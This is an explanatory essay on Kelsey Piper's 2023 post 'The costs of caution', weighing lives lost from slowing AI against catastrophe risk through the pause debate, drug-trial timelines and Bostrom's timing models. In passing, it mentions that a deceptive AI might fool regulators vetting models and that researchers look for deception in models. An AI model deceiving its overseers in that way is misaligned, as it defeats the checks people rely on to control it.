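# Kelsey Piper's "The costs of caution" and what slowing AI gives up

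## The post and the 2023 call for a pause

On 1 May 2023 the journalist Kelsey Piper published "The costs of caution", a short blog post about what the world gives up if it develops artificial intelligence more slowly. A month earlier, an open letter had asked AI companies to pause the training of more powerful models for six months, and Piper was answering a man who had objected to such calls on behalf of the dying. She argued that a slower pace could mean a great many lives lost, because advanced AI might cure diseases long before human researchers would. She still wanted AI development to slow down because she thought the risk of an irreversible catastrophe was too high.

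Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the intellectual work humans do, including research. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The catastrophe Piper has in mind is human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI.

A pause halts the training of more powerful models for a fixed or open-ended period. A slowdown is any policy, including a pause, that makes AI capabilities advance later than they otherwise would. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) counted as slowdowns a general drop in the pace of progress (for example, because funding fell), a shift of people and money from risky work to other work, and a halt to some kinds of work until researchers have strong confidence in their safety. Piper favoured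 a slowdown but had doubts about the proposed pause.

Piper was then a staff writer at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox; she now covers AI, science and politics for a magazine, according to The Argument's *The Team*. Her co-blogger was Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). In *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra and Piper describe their blog as about AI futurism and AI alignment. They started it to share their thinking with a broader audience, because much of it was unwritten or sat in long technical reports. The podcast feed, *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, lists both names on the audio version of the post, but the "I" in the text is Piper.

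### The open letter

In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter went public on 29 March 2023 (the institute's page is dated 22 March), two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, its newest language model at the time. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, whose institute, Mila, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The letter now has more than 31,000 signatures.

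The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, with independent audits. Two days after the letter's release, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that the request was narrow. It covered only training runs above some threshold of computation, which few companies could reach, and did not apply to other research or existing products.

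Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) collected some objections to the pause, including one from an investor who was certain that China and Russia would carry on regardless. The institute replied that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. Others thought the proposal didn't go far enough. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME for shutting down AI scaling altogether, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be*.

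The letter's drafters described a long "AI summer" in which people would reap the rewards of the powerful AI systems they already had. On that view, a pause seems to sacrifice little, because society keeps what exists and waits a little for the rest. Anyone who expects the largest rewards to come from systems that nobody has built yet will see the delay as a loss that the letter leaves out.

### Piper's first answer

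Piper (2023) responded on 30 March in *Is it time for a pause?*, writing that if it were up to her, she would slow AI development at once and slow it further later. Many people building AI systems expected a world-changing one within three to five years. She thought they were reasonably likely to be wrong, though she wasn't sure, and suspected they would be right given fifteen or twenty years. She was much more hopeful about humanity coping if it had twenty years than if it had five.

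Piper thought more time would help because researchers by then had models capable enough to study. For decades, people had speculated about alignment without much to experiment on. Now researchers could try to change a model's behaviour, measure what it can do, and look for signs of deception. She expected five years of such work on existing models to achieve a lot.

She had four doubts about the letter itself. She would rather have labs commit to outside audits for dangerous capabilities, with oversight before a dangerous training run begins, because pauses are hard to enforce. She worried that the letter asked for too little, and that a one-off pause might mislead people about how much the problem demands. She asked what anyone would do with the six months, since the pause would look meaningless if labs went straight back to work afterwards. She also noticed that it would affect almost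 no one except OpenAI, as most labs could not have trained anything larger than GPT-4 within six months anyway. Rivals might use the time to build models of GPT-4's size, and OpenAI might then respond with an even bigger training run than it had planned. She and the institute flatly disagreed about whether six months is long enough for competitors to gain ground.

She cared most about a later pause, when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete, and thought it should last as long as the alignment work takes. A pause in 2023 was, in her view, useful mainly as a step towards that one. She did not discuss what would be lost by waiting.

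### The objection from AI's benefits

Other people were already discussing what a pause would give up. On the day of the letter's release, Fortune (2023) quoted Andrew Ng, a well-known deep-learning researcher and entrepreneur, who called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and pointed to new uses of AI in education, healthcare and food. On 7 April, Ng and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, held an online talk titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng said that a model better than GPT-4 would improve all the applications people were building to help others, so stopping would "create a lot of harm". LeCun thought the call for a pause suggested "a new wave of obscurantism". He said the Ottoman Empire had stopped the printing press and become an intellectual backwater as a result. He thought governments should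 regulate products and leave research alone. Ng (2023) summarized the case in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, writing that a pause would slow valuable innovations and do little good.

Both halves of that verdict depend on Ng's belief that AGI was decades away. He spoke of thirty or fifty years, over which six more months of preparation would make little difference. On that timeline, the harm he saw in a pause was also ordinary, since it meant useful software would improve later. Piper thought AGI might be much closer, which would increase both the danger of continuing and the benefits lost by stopping.

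People who worried about AI risk were familiar with a larger possible loss from delay. In 2022, Grace had listed among the motives for not slowing down that people alive now might die just before AI could give them very long and happy lives, even if a delay would be fine for later generations. She was not sure the dilemma was real, because narrower AI tools could perhaps advance medicine and longevity without AGI.

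Josh Cason made the point more personally on Twitter. He asked for a show of hands from anyone who has a terminal illness or loves someone who does, believes AI could speed up medicine exponentially, and "doesn't have til Christmas, to wait on your make believe moratorium". Piper quoted the tweet at the top of "The costs of caution" and said the objection deserved a full discussion.

Taken literally, the tweet is wrong about whom a delay would harm. Someone who will die before Christmas 2023 gains from faster AI only if the cure arrives before then, which Piper's own guesses about timing make very unlikely. A six-month delay in the cures would harm people who fall ill later and die in the six months between when the cures would have arrived and when they do. These people are easy to overlook because nobody can name them in advance, but there is no obvious reason to count their deaths for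 less. Piper does not draw this distinction, and her argument does not depend on Cason's version being exact.

### The argument step by step

She does not number her premises. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI would save and improve lives on a vast scale, and soon after it arrives.
2. Slowing AI development delays those gains.
3. Going slower lowers the chance of a catastrophe.
4. The reduction in risk is worth more than what the delay costs.
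5. So AI development should slow down.

Most of the post is about the potential benefits of advanced AI, the only premise Piper argues for in any depth. She begins with disease, the deaths of small children, poverty and factory farming, and notes that too few scientists and engineers work on any of them. She argues that AI that could do all their work would end the shortage, and she expects cures within years of its arrival.

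Piper takes for granted that a slowdown delays the gains from AI. This is close to true by definition if the gains come from the same systems that the slowdown holds back. In her account they do, because she is counting on AI that can do a researcher's whole job. If specialised medical models could deliver much of the benefit, as Grace suspected, a policy aimed only at the largest general models would cause far fewer deaths than Piper fears.

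"The costs of caution" gives about a sentence to the claim that going slower makes AI safer, saying that it is worth taking time to get this right, understand what people are building and think about its effects. Piper's reasoning is in her March post, in the passage about experiments on existing models. A footnote adds that the level of risk she fears assumes little progress on how to build such systems safely. Most of her hope rests on people slowing down and working this out, or on powerful AI proving hard enough to build that the delay happens by itself. She is optimistic if there is a lot more time.

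That footnote matters because it makes the danger depend on whether safety research is ready when AGI arrives. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if people use it to advance that research. If nobody learned anything about alignment during years of delay, people whom earlier AI could have saved would die, and AGI would be no safer. Her earlier question about the six-month pause raised the same issue on a smaller scale.

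When Piper weighs the benefits of faster AI against the risk, she only states a judgement, that the risk "seems too high". She gives no probability of catastrophe and no figure for how much risk a year of delay would have to remove. Instead she writes about her own family. Since she was fifteen, she had hoped that the science of ageing would advance fast enough for her grandparents to see their great-great-grandchildren marry. They were now in their nineties, and she thought that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of more than a few extra years, but she still asked for a slowdown. The passage doesn't prove that the trade is a good one, but it shows that she had considered who would be harmed by a delay.

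Piper wants to correct some of her fellow advocates of caution, who had asked why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys. She answers that optimists and pessimists both assume that today's chatbots are an early stage of research towards "a second intelligent species". If that is false, there is little to fear, but if it is true, a pause would delay more than a toy. The argument works against people who fear AGI specifically. It is weaker against those who fear narrower dangers, because a system might be able to design deadly viruses but unable to run a programme of medical research.

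### Her place in the 2023 debate

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing AI among people who all considered AI dangerous. Scott Alexander summarised it the next month in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and found five positions.

| Position | What its supporters want | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple pause | A halt for six months or another fixed term, as in the open letter | Hardware keeps improving meanwhile, so progress jumps when the halt ends; the most careful labs lose ground |
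| Surgical pause | A halt just before AI becomes dangerous, as long as the lead over rivals allows | Nobody may recognise the moment or know the size of the lead |
| Regulatory pause | A halt until an agency can vet the most advanced models | Regulators tend to block good things too, and a deceptive AI might fool them |
| Total stop | A ban on frontier models that lasts decades, if possible | Other countries, better algorithms and cheaper chips erode the ban |
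| No pause | The current rate of progress | It gives alignment research no extra time |

The organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple pause. Alexander attributed this to the letter having been a compromise, which people signed to show support for one of the stronger positions. Piper had said much the same about the letter's limits in March. She wanted to stop at the brink of AI that makes humans obsolete, which is a surgical pause, and the audits she proposed belong with the regulatory pause. But she also wanted to start slowing immediately, which fits neither label well. Supporters of a surgical pause would rather save the delay for later, when researchers have more advanced models to study, whereas Piper thought the models of 2023 were already good enough to learn from.

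Nora Belrose made the sharpest challenge to Piper's argument in that debate, denying that a pause would make anyone safer. Belrose predicted that research would move to illegal labs and less careful countries, and that safety work would have to wait for government approval. If she was right, delay would lead to more deaths and also add risk, so there would be no trade-off to weigh. Matthew Barnett feared that a pause might never end. David Manheim, who favoured regulation, concluded from the debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions and very little was about values.

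Alexander hardly mentions deaths from disease among the objections he records. He comes closest in an aside on American drug regulation, which he says keeps medicines safe but causes unnecessary delays that kill hundreds of thousands of people. He thought a similar loss of life might be acceptable for AI if the alternative was the end of the world. But he also raised a risk of delay that Piper had not included. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI would be dead or in steep decline within a century at over 50%, most likely because of engineered pandemics. He still thought short, carefully designed pauses were worthwhile, but he did not think the same of giving up AI for good.

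## Whether advanced AI would save lives so quickly

Slowing AI gives up as much as Piper fears only if advanced AI would save lives on a vast scale soon after it arrives. She starts from the roughly 150,000 deaths that occur worldwide each day, and she thinks sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of them. Five million families bury a child under five every year. Hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty, and tens of billions of animals suffer on factory farms.

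Piper's figures are consistent with official data. Recent United Nations estimates imply more than 60 million deaths a year, or roughly 170,000 a day, including slightly under five million deaths of children under five. The World Bank counts around 800 million people in extreme poverty, using a line it raised to three dollars a day in 2025. The UN's food agency records more than 80 billion land animals slaughtered each year, but it does not count factory-farmed animals separately.

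The claim that nearly all deaths are preventable is much bolder. Most people who die are old, and if one of their diseases is cured, they often die of another a few years later. Preventing nearly all deaths would therefore require treating ageing itself.

### From one trained model to hundreds of millions of researchers

Piper writes that tens of thousands of scientists, engineers and policymakers work on problems such as vaccines, cancer and clean energy, and that every field has dozens of useful subproblems nobody is working on. She hopes AI will fill these gaps.

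She expects AI to master AI research first and then improve itself until it far exceeds human experts in every field, including at designing medical experiments and getting through bureaucracy. On their blog, Cotra and Piper suggested that a lab with AI able to replace all its employees could multiply its workforce by 100,000 and might have vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

Piper's estimate of the number of AI researchers draws on Tom Davidson, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He argued that the computing power needed to train "GPT-6" could run tens of millions of tasks in parallel. In 2023, "GPT-6" meant a model of a projected size, two generations after GPT-4, not the product GPT-6 Astra, which Fortune (2026) described as newly released in September 2026.

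The estimate works because training takes far more computation than running a single copy. During training, the chips process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a few months. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, so the same chips can later generate text at a very high rate. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson gave a toy example in which the training chips could run 40 million forward passes a second, where a forward pass is one run through the network and typically produces one token.

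A calculation based on real hardware gives a similar number. According to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, Meta trained its model Llama 3 70B on about 24,000 chips, each of which can run a model at around 2,000 tokens a second. Together, the chips could produce about 48 million tokens a second.

The equivalent number of researchers depends on how many tokens match a second of expert thought. Davidson acknowledged that early AGI might need a thousand forward passes to match that second, which would make his 40 million equivalent to about 40,000 people. That would still transform AI research, where he estimated that hundreds of people were advancing the best systems. In medicine, it would only roughly double the number of researchers Piper says there are.

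Reaching hundreds of millions of AI workers would take more chips, or AI that needs much less computing power to run. Piper expects other AI systems to work on both. Davidson thought AGI might make software progress ten times faster, and he pointed out that a tenfold gain in running efficiency would be like going from 30 million workers to 300 million. Piper's number is plausible on those assumptions, though it may not be reached until some time after AGI arrives.

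Piper concludes that medical research would get more than a thousand times the present effort. She argues that anyone who thought humans might cure cancer by 2200 should therefore see a good chance of a cure within years of AI that can do the research humans do. If that AI arrived in 2030, human scientists would have 170 years of work left. If progress rose in proportion to effort, a thousandfold increase would finish that work in about two months. Piper only says "years", so her conclusion could hold even if most of the extra effort were wasted, since a cure within ten years would require research to go 17 times faster.

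Davidson had talked to many economists who doubted even that, because they expected bottlenecks elsewhere. In the most extreme version of their view, no amount of extra thinking could make progress more than two or three times faster. The discussion was about AI research, where Davidson thought the strongest objection was that large computing experiments take weeks or months. He suggested that AI could get more out of each experiment by catching bugs beforehand, stopping runs early and studying the results more carefully. But he thought nobody knew how much this would help, because few fields have received a huge amount of extra thinking while their other inputs stayed the same. Biology seems even harder to speed up, since its experiments have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond.

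### Trials, manufacturing and distribution

When the post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that scientists designed the COVID vaccine very quickly, but human trials, manufacturing and distribution took much longer. Hundreds of millions of researchers would speed up medicine a lot, but perhaps not by a century.

Another commenter replied that such delays are small compared with the time saved. If AGI arrived in 2035 and a cancer cure then needed several years of trials and production, patients could have it in 2040 instead of 2200. AI might also shorten the delays. It could find highly reliable ways to test drugs without human trials, which might persuade regulators to change their rules or patients to buy the drugs in countries that allow their sale. A hundred million highly capable remote workers could plan every step of manufacturing and distribution, and later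 design robots for the physical work.

Current development times show how much depends on those shortcuts. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the usual length of each trial phase, citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the table below, "several months" counts as six, and the FDA's review also takes six months, roughly the time it has for a psoriasis drug in pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The table assumes that discovery and laboratory work take five years and that AI speeds up only that stage, by a factor of a thousand.

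| Stage | Today | With discovery 1,000 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery and laboratory work | 5 years (assumed) | 2 days |
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 6 months | 6 months |
| Phase 2: signs that the drug works | 6 months to 2 years | 6 months to 2 years |
| Phase 3: large comparison trial | 1 to 4 years | 1 to 4 years |
| FDA review | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 7.5 to 12 years | 2.5 to 7 years |

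Drug development as a whole becomes only about two or three times faster. Even so, patients would get the drug within years of AGI, as Piper expects, if the first candidate works.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs that enter clinical trials pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those that remain pass Phase 3, so only six or seven in every hundred pass all three. A failure in Phase 3 can set researchers back years, and if they base the next drug on what they learned from the first trial, it has to go through the same phases.

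Companies can test many drugs at once, but every trial needs patients, and a Phase 3 trial alone needs 300 to 3,000. Testing a thousand times more candidates would require roughly a thousand times more volunteers unless the drugs were also better. The quality of AI's ideas may therefore matter more than their number. If AI understood biology well enough to choose drugs that nearly always work, it would avoid whole rounds of failed trials.

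### Amodei's estimate

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, made a similar forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) with these bottlenecks in mind. He imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it would still be limited by slow experiments, missing data, the complexity of living things, and human constraints such as trial rules. He guessed that biology would advance about ten times faster, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

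At that rate, Piper's 170 years of cancer research would take 17 years. Amodei was more hopeful about cancer because he thought human scientists were already on track to eliminate most of it this century, with death rates falling by about 2% a year. So the two forecasts differ in their estimates of how much work is left as well as how much AI would help.

Amodei based the tenfold figure on how biology has advanced. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests to him that talent is the scarce input. Many could also have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Amodei doubted that AI could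 speed up progress a hundredfold, because some experiments must be done in sequence and each takes time.

The CRISPR example relies on hindsight. It shows that the discovery was possible earlier, but not how many equally promising ideas from the 1980s would have led nowhere. Even a much cleverer researcher might have had to test many of them.

Amodei was also optimistic about clinical trials. He blamed some of the delay on bureaucracy, but more of it on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. He thought a drug might need about a year from start to finish, which would leave time for several attempts within a decade.

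Ageing is harder because it takes decades, and a trial could take as long. Amodei thought researchers would need reliable biological markers of ageing to see whether a treatment works without waiting for people to grow old. Piper's grandparents were already in their nineties, so even a tenfold acceleration might well have come too late for them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Amodei thought AI of this kind could arrive as early as 2026. Public models had not reached that level by November. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) describes a test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Piper's forecast starts from AI that can do a researcher's whole job, so its timing remains untested.

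AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where a proof is finished once someone has checked it. In December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026). A team of AI agents produced the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. This supports Piper's view that AI can contribute to original research. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly an idea becomes a treatment, because treatments have to be tested in patients.

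Protein design is closer to medicine. OpenAI (2026) reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, though specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* that laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and that about 11% of the designs bound. That rate is useful to a laboratory that can test a hundred designs and keep about eleven. But binding is an early step, and a protein that binds its target can still be unsafe or fail to treat the disease.

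No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from the Japanese company Takeda. It beat a rival drug, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison, as Gardner reported in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). The FDA is reviewing it and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum. Whether AI discovered zasocitinib is debatable, because Nimbus, the company that found it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered.

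Rentosertib is a clearer example. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to develop it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). At the usual pace, the trial will end between late 2027 and late 2030. Other candidates have failed, including one that its developer dropped in Phase 1 and another that didn't get past Phase 2a.

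These drugs are a weak test of Piper's prediction because their developers used AI for only some steps of discovery, while she was writing about AI that does everything a medical researcher does. But they show that a drug found with AI's help still has to go through the same trials as any other, so for now the slow stages in the table take as long as before.

### Whether cures would reach the poor

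A different commenter on Piper's post doubted that new cures would help the people who most need them. The commenter wrote that cures already exist for many of the worst diseases, but people go without them because they cannot pay. In the commenter's view, AGI might bring longer lives to the rich and bigger houses to the middle class but do little for the poorest.

Piper's own figures support this objection. Many of the five million children she cites die of pneumonia, diarrhoea or malaria, which doctors already know how to prevent or treat, so a shortage of medical researchers is not the main reason for those deaths. Piper also hopes that economic progress will make food and medicine cheap enough for people who can't afford them today, which would matter more for these children than new cures.

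The best answer to the objection is Amodei's argument that new technology can make treatments easier to deliver as well as more effective. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment each time they catch it, so a vaccine that people take once would simplify the task. Genetically altered mosquitoes could stop the disease from spreading without health workers having to reach every patient. Public health campaigns have also succeeded before. Vaccination eliminated smallpox in the 1970s, and polio and guinea worm are nearly gone.

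He guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He was less confident about economic growth, which depends more on institutions and is vulnerable to corruption. He said that success in either would take a huge effort from governments, charities and AI companies. Even on his estimate, many people in the poorest countries would be waiting for treatments a decade after powerful AI arrived.

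## Weighing deaths from delay against the risk of catastrophe

Piper never said how much a slowdown would have to reduce the risk from AI to justify the deaths from delay, but we can make a rough estimate from her mortality figure. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die each year, or 0.67% of a world population of 8.2 billion. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its probability by 0.67 percentage points also saves 55 million lives on average. So a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by that much, for example from 10% to 9.33%.

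Whether a year's delay could achieve this depends a lot on the starting risk. If the risk is 10%, safety researchers would have to remove about a fifteenth of it. At 1% they would have to remove two thirds, and at 0.5% even removing all of it would not make up for the deaths from the delay. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely can accept everything Piper writes about the benefits of AI and still oppose a slowdown.

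The calculation assumes that AI would end all deaths on the day it arrives. This overstates the harm of delay, because new treatments need trials and then have to reach patients. If AI would have saved only half of the people who die in that year, the required reduction falls to about 0.33 points. AI would also have saved them only if it had gone well, so a 50% chance of catastrophe halves the figure again. If AI cures diseases but not ageing, counting lives instead of years of life also overstates the harm, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while a catastrophe would also kill the young.

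Other omissions make delay look less harmful than it is. The figure leaves out the illness, poverty and animal suffering that Piper hoped AI would reduce, as well as any pandemics or wars that AI might help prevent. It also doesn't show whether delay lowers the risk at all. Nobody has measured how much safer a year of extra research makes AI. If Belrose was right that a pause would push the work to less careful developers, delay could even raise the risk.

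### Whether future people count

The break-even figure counts only people who already exist, an approach philosophers call the person-affecting view. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist later. On that view, extinction is far worse than 8.2 billion deaths because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the impersonal view to delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He summarizes the result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), writing that even a very long delay in technology can be the best choice if it lowers existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Suppose, for example, that humanity could flourish for another billion years. A year's delay gives up a billionth of that future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point preserves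 a hundredth of it. That reduction in risk would justify up to ten million years of delay.

In a 2013 paper, quoted by the mathematician Olle Häggström in *Full speed ahead!*, Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at no less than 100 million lives, or nearly two years of deaths worldwide. Piper's conclusion follows easily from such numbers if delay makes AI any safer. But her post is mostly about people alive now, including her grandparents, and Bostrom's 2026 paper is also about people alive now.

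### Now or never

Bostrom deliberately took the person-affecting view in that paper and left future generations for later work. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during an operation but will certainly die without one. He rejects the common comparison of building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette.

His first model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that AI kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

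(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%.

The limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The result therefore depends on a cure for ageing, the boldest part of Piper's forecast. Bostrom told critics online that it would be misleading to read the model as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and it leaves out the option of waiting.

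### How long to wait

The next model includes that option. Before AGI, people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. After a successful launch, the rate drops to 1 in 1,400 a year. Safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. The table gives some of Bostrom's results for the delay that maximises life expectancy.

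| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

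Launching early makes more sense when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If research is slow, people die waiting for little improvement, and if it is fast, the work is soon done. The longest waits are justified when research moves at a moderate pace.

A simplified version, in which successful AI ends death altogether, shows where these numbers come from. Let p be the current risk, k the rate at which it falls and m the rate at which people die. Waiting lowers the risk at the rate k × p, but people who would have survived a successful launch die in the meantime, at the rate m × (1 − p). Waiting is better as long as the first rate is larger, so the best time to launch is when p has fallen to m/(m + k). Bostrom's appendix gives the same rule, except that he subtracts the small death rate after AGI from the m in the numerator.

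If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the rule gives a wait of about 9 years with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, by which time the risk is 20%. With Piper's death rate of 0.67%, the wait is about 21 years and the remaining risk is about 6%.

The gap arises because Bostrom derives his rate from remaining life expectancy, while many people alive today are young and will die decades from now. At a constant 2.5% a year, 22% of people alive today would die within ten years, compared with 6 or 7% at the current rate. Their death rate would rise as they aged, but if it had reached 1% by the time of the launch, the best wait would still be about 17 years. Bostrom's model therefore probably overstates the harm from the first decade or two of delay.

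The same rule works on the impersonal view if m is the yearly chance that humanity destroys itself without AI, and if safe AI would remove that danger. Alexander's guess of at least a 50% chance of ruin within a century comes to about 0.7% a year, almost exactly the current death rate, so the best wait is again around 20 years. If the chance is 1% per century, the best wait is about 62 years. Anyone as worried as Alexander about a world without AI therefore has little reason to wait longer for the sake of future generations than for people alive now.

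Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two dangers and was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He worried that selfish actors who value their own survival would rationally accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques may not make the world safer if they lower the risk enough to tempt these actors into launching AGI earlier.

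### Discounting and better lives

Bostrom then discounts later years at 3% a year, which favours waiting because most of the 1,400 years lie so far ahead that they hardly count. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years, and 40 years about 18, so the now-or-never limit falls from 97% to 44%. If life after AGI is also twice as good, the case for an early launch gets stronger again. Finally, he allows for people who value each extra year less than the one before, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it.

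The next table applies these changes to a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount | 3% discount, life twice as good | As before, with extra years worth less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
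| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

The assumptions about value make little difference when safety research moves quickly, but when it barely moves, they can change the answer from launching immediately to never launching.

An average also hides differences between people's interests. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while the young and healthy can wait longer for better odds. Giving extra weight to the worst off would generally shorten the best delay.

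### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The discussion so far has been based on a steady fall in risk, but Bostrom doubts that the risk would fall steadily. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its precursors. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He expects safety research to advance rapidly for weeks or months, fairly fast for perhaps a year after that, and then much more slowly. In most of his scenarios, the best plan includes a pause of months or a few years once AGI exists. In many of them, it is also best to reach AGI sooner than the world otherwise would, so that this productive period starts earlier. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

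Like Bostrom, Piper wanted a pause just before the final system is launched, but she also wanted a slowdown starting in 2023. Bostrom's advice is better if most of the important work needs the final system, and Piper's is better if much of it can be done on earlier systems. Bostrom's approach also requires people to stop at the right moment, when the pressure to launch may be greatest.

In a further version, the decision to launch depends on safety tests. The risk when AGI first appears is unknown, with seven levels from 1% to 99% assumed to be equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and its chance of failing equals its current risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Relying on test results resembles the outside audits Piper preferred to a fixed pause, but such tests mainly catch terrible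 systems and cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

Medicine could also change the timing. Bostrom calculates that if doctors were about to slow the age-related decline in health by 90% without AGI, waiting 50 years would lead to fewer deaths than waiting 10 years does now. The narrower medical AI that Grace hopes for would therefore also reduce the deaths from delaying the dangerous systems. Bostrom treats this as a side case, and he stresses that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, because nobody controls the date of AGI and a badly run pause could make things worse.

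### Why economic models disagree

Economists who study the same trade-off have reached very different conclusions. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagined a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

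In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) show that the extinction risk a planner would accept for faster growth depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value, which is set by a parameter called risk aversion. In one of their cases, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3%, and a misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately. If risk aversion is 1, the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of extinction. At 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28% (one sentence in the paper misprints it as 0.0028%). At 2, it is about 0.001%.

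The drop is so steep because, when risk aversion is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling however much consumption grows. People close to that ceiling gain almost nothing from becoming richer and lose nearly everything if they die. When risk aversion is 1 or less, wellbeing can rise without limit as consumption grows, so enough growth can outweigh almost any risk.

The 0.28% limit depends on how Growiec and Prettner scale consumption. They measure it in multiples of the level below which a person dies, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. If the multiple were 100, the same equations would give a limit of about 6%. The 0.28% figure is therefore an unreliable guide to policy, even for someone who shares their view of risk.

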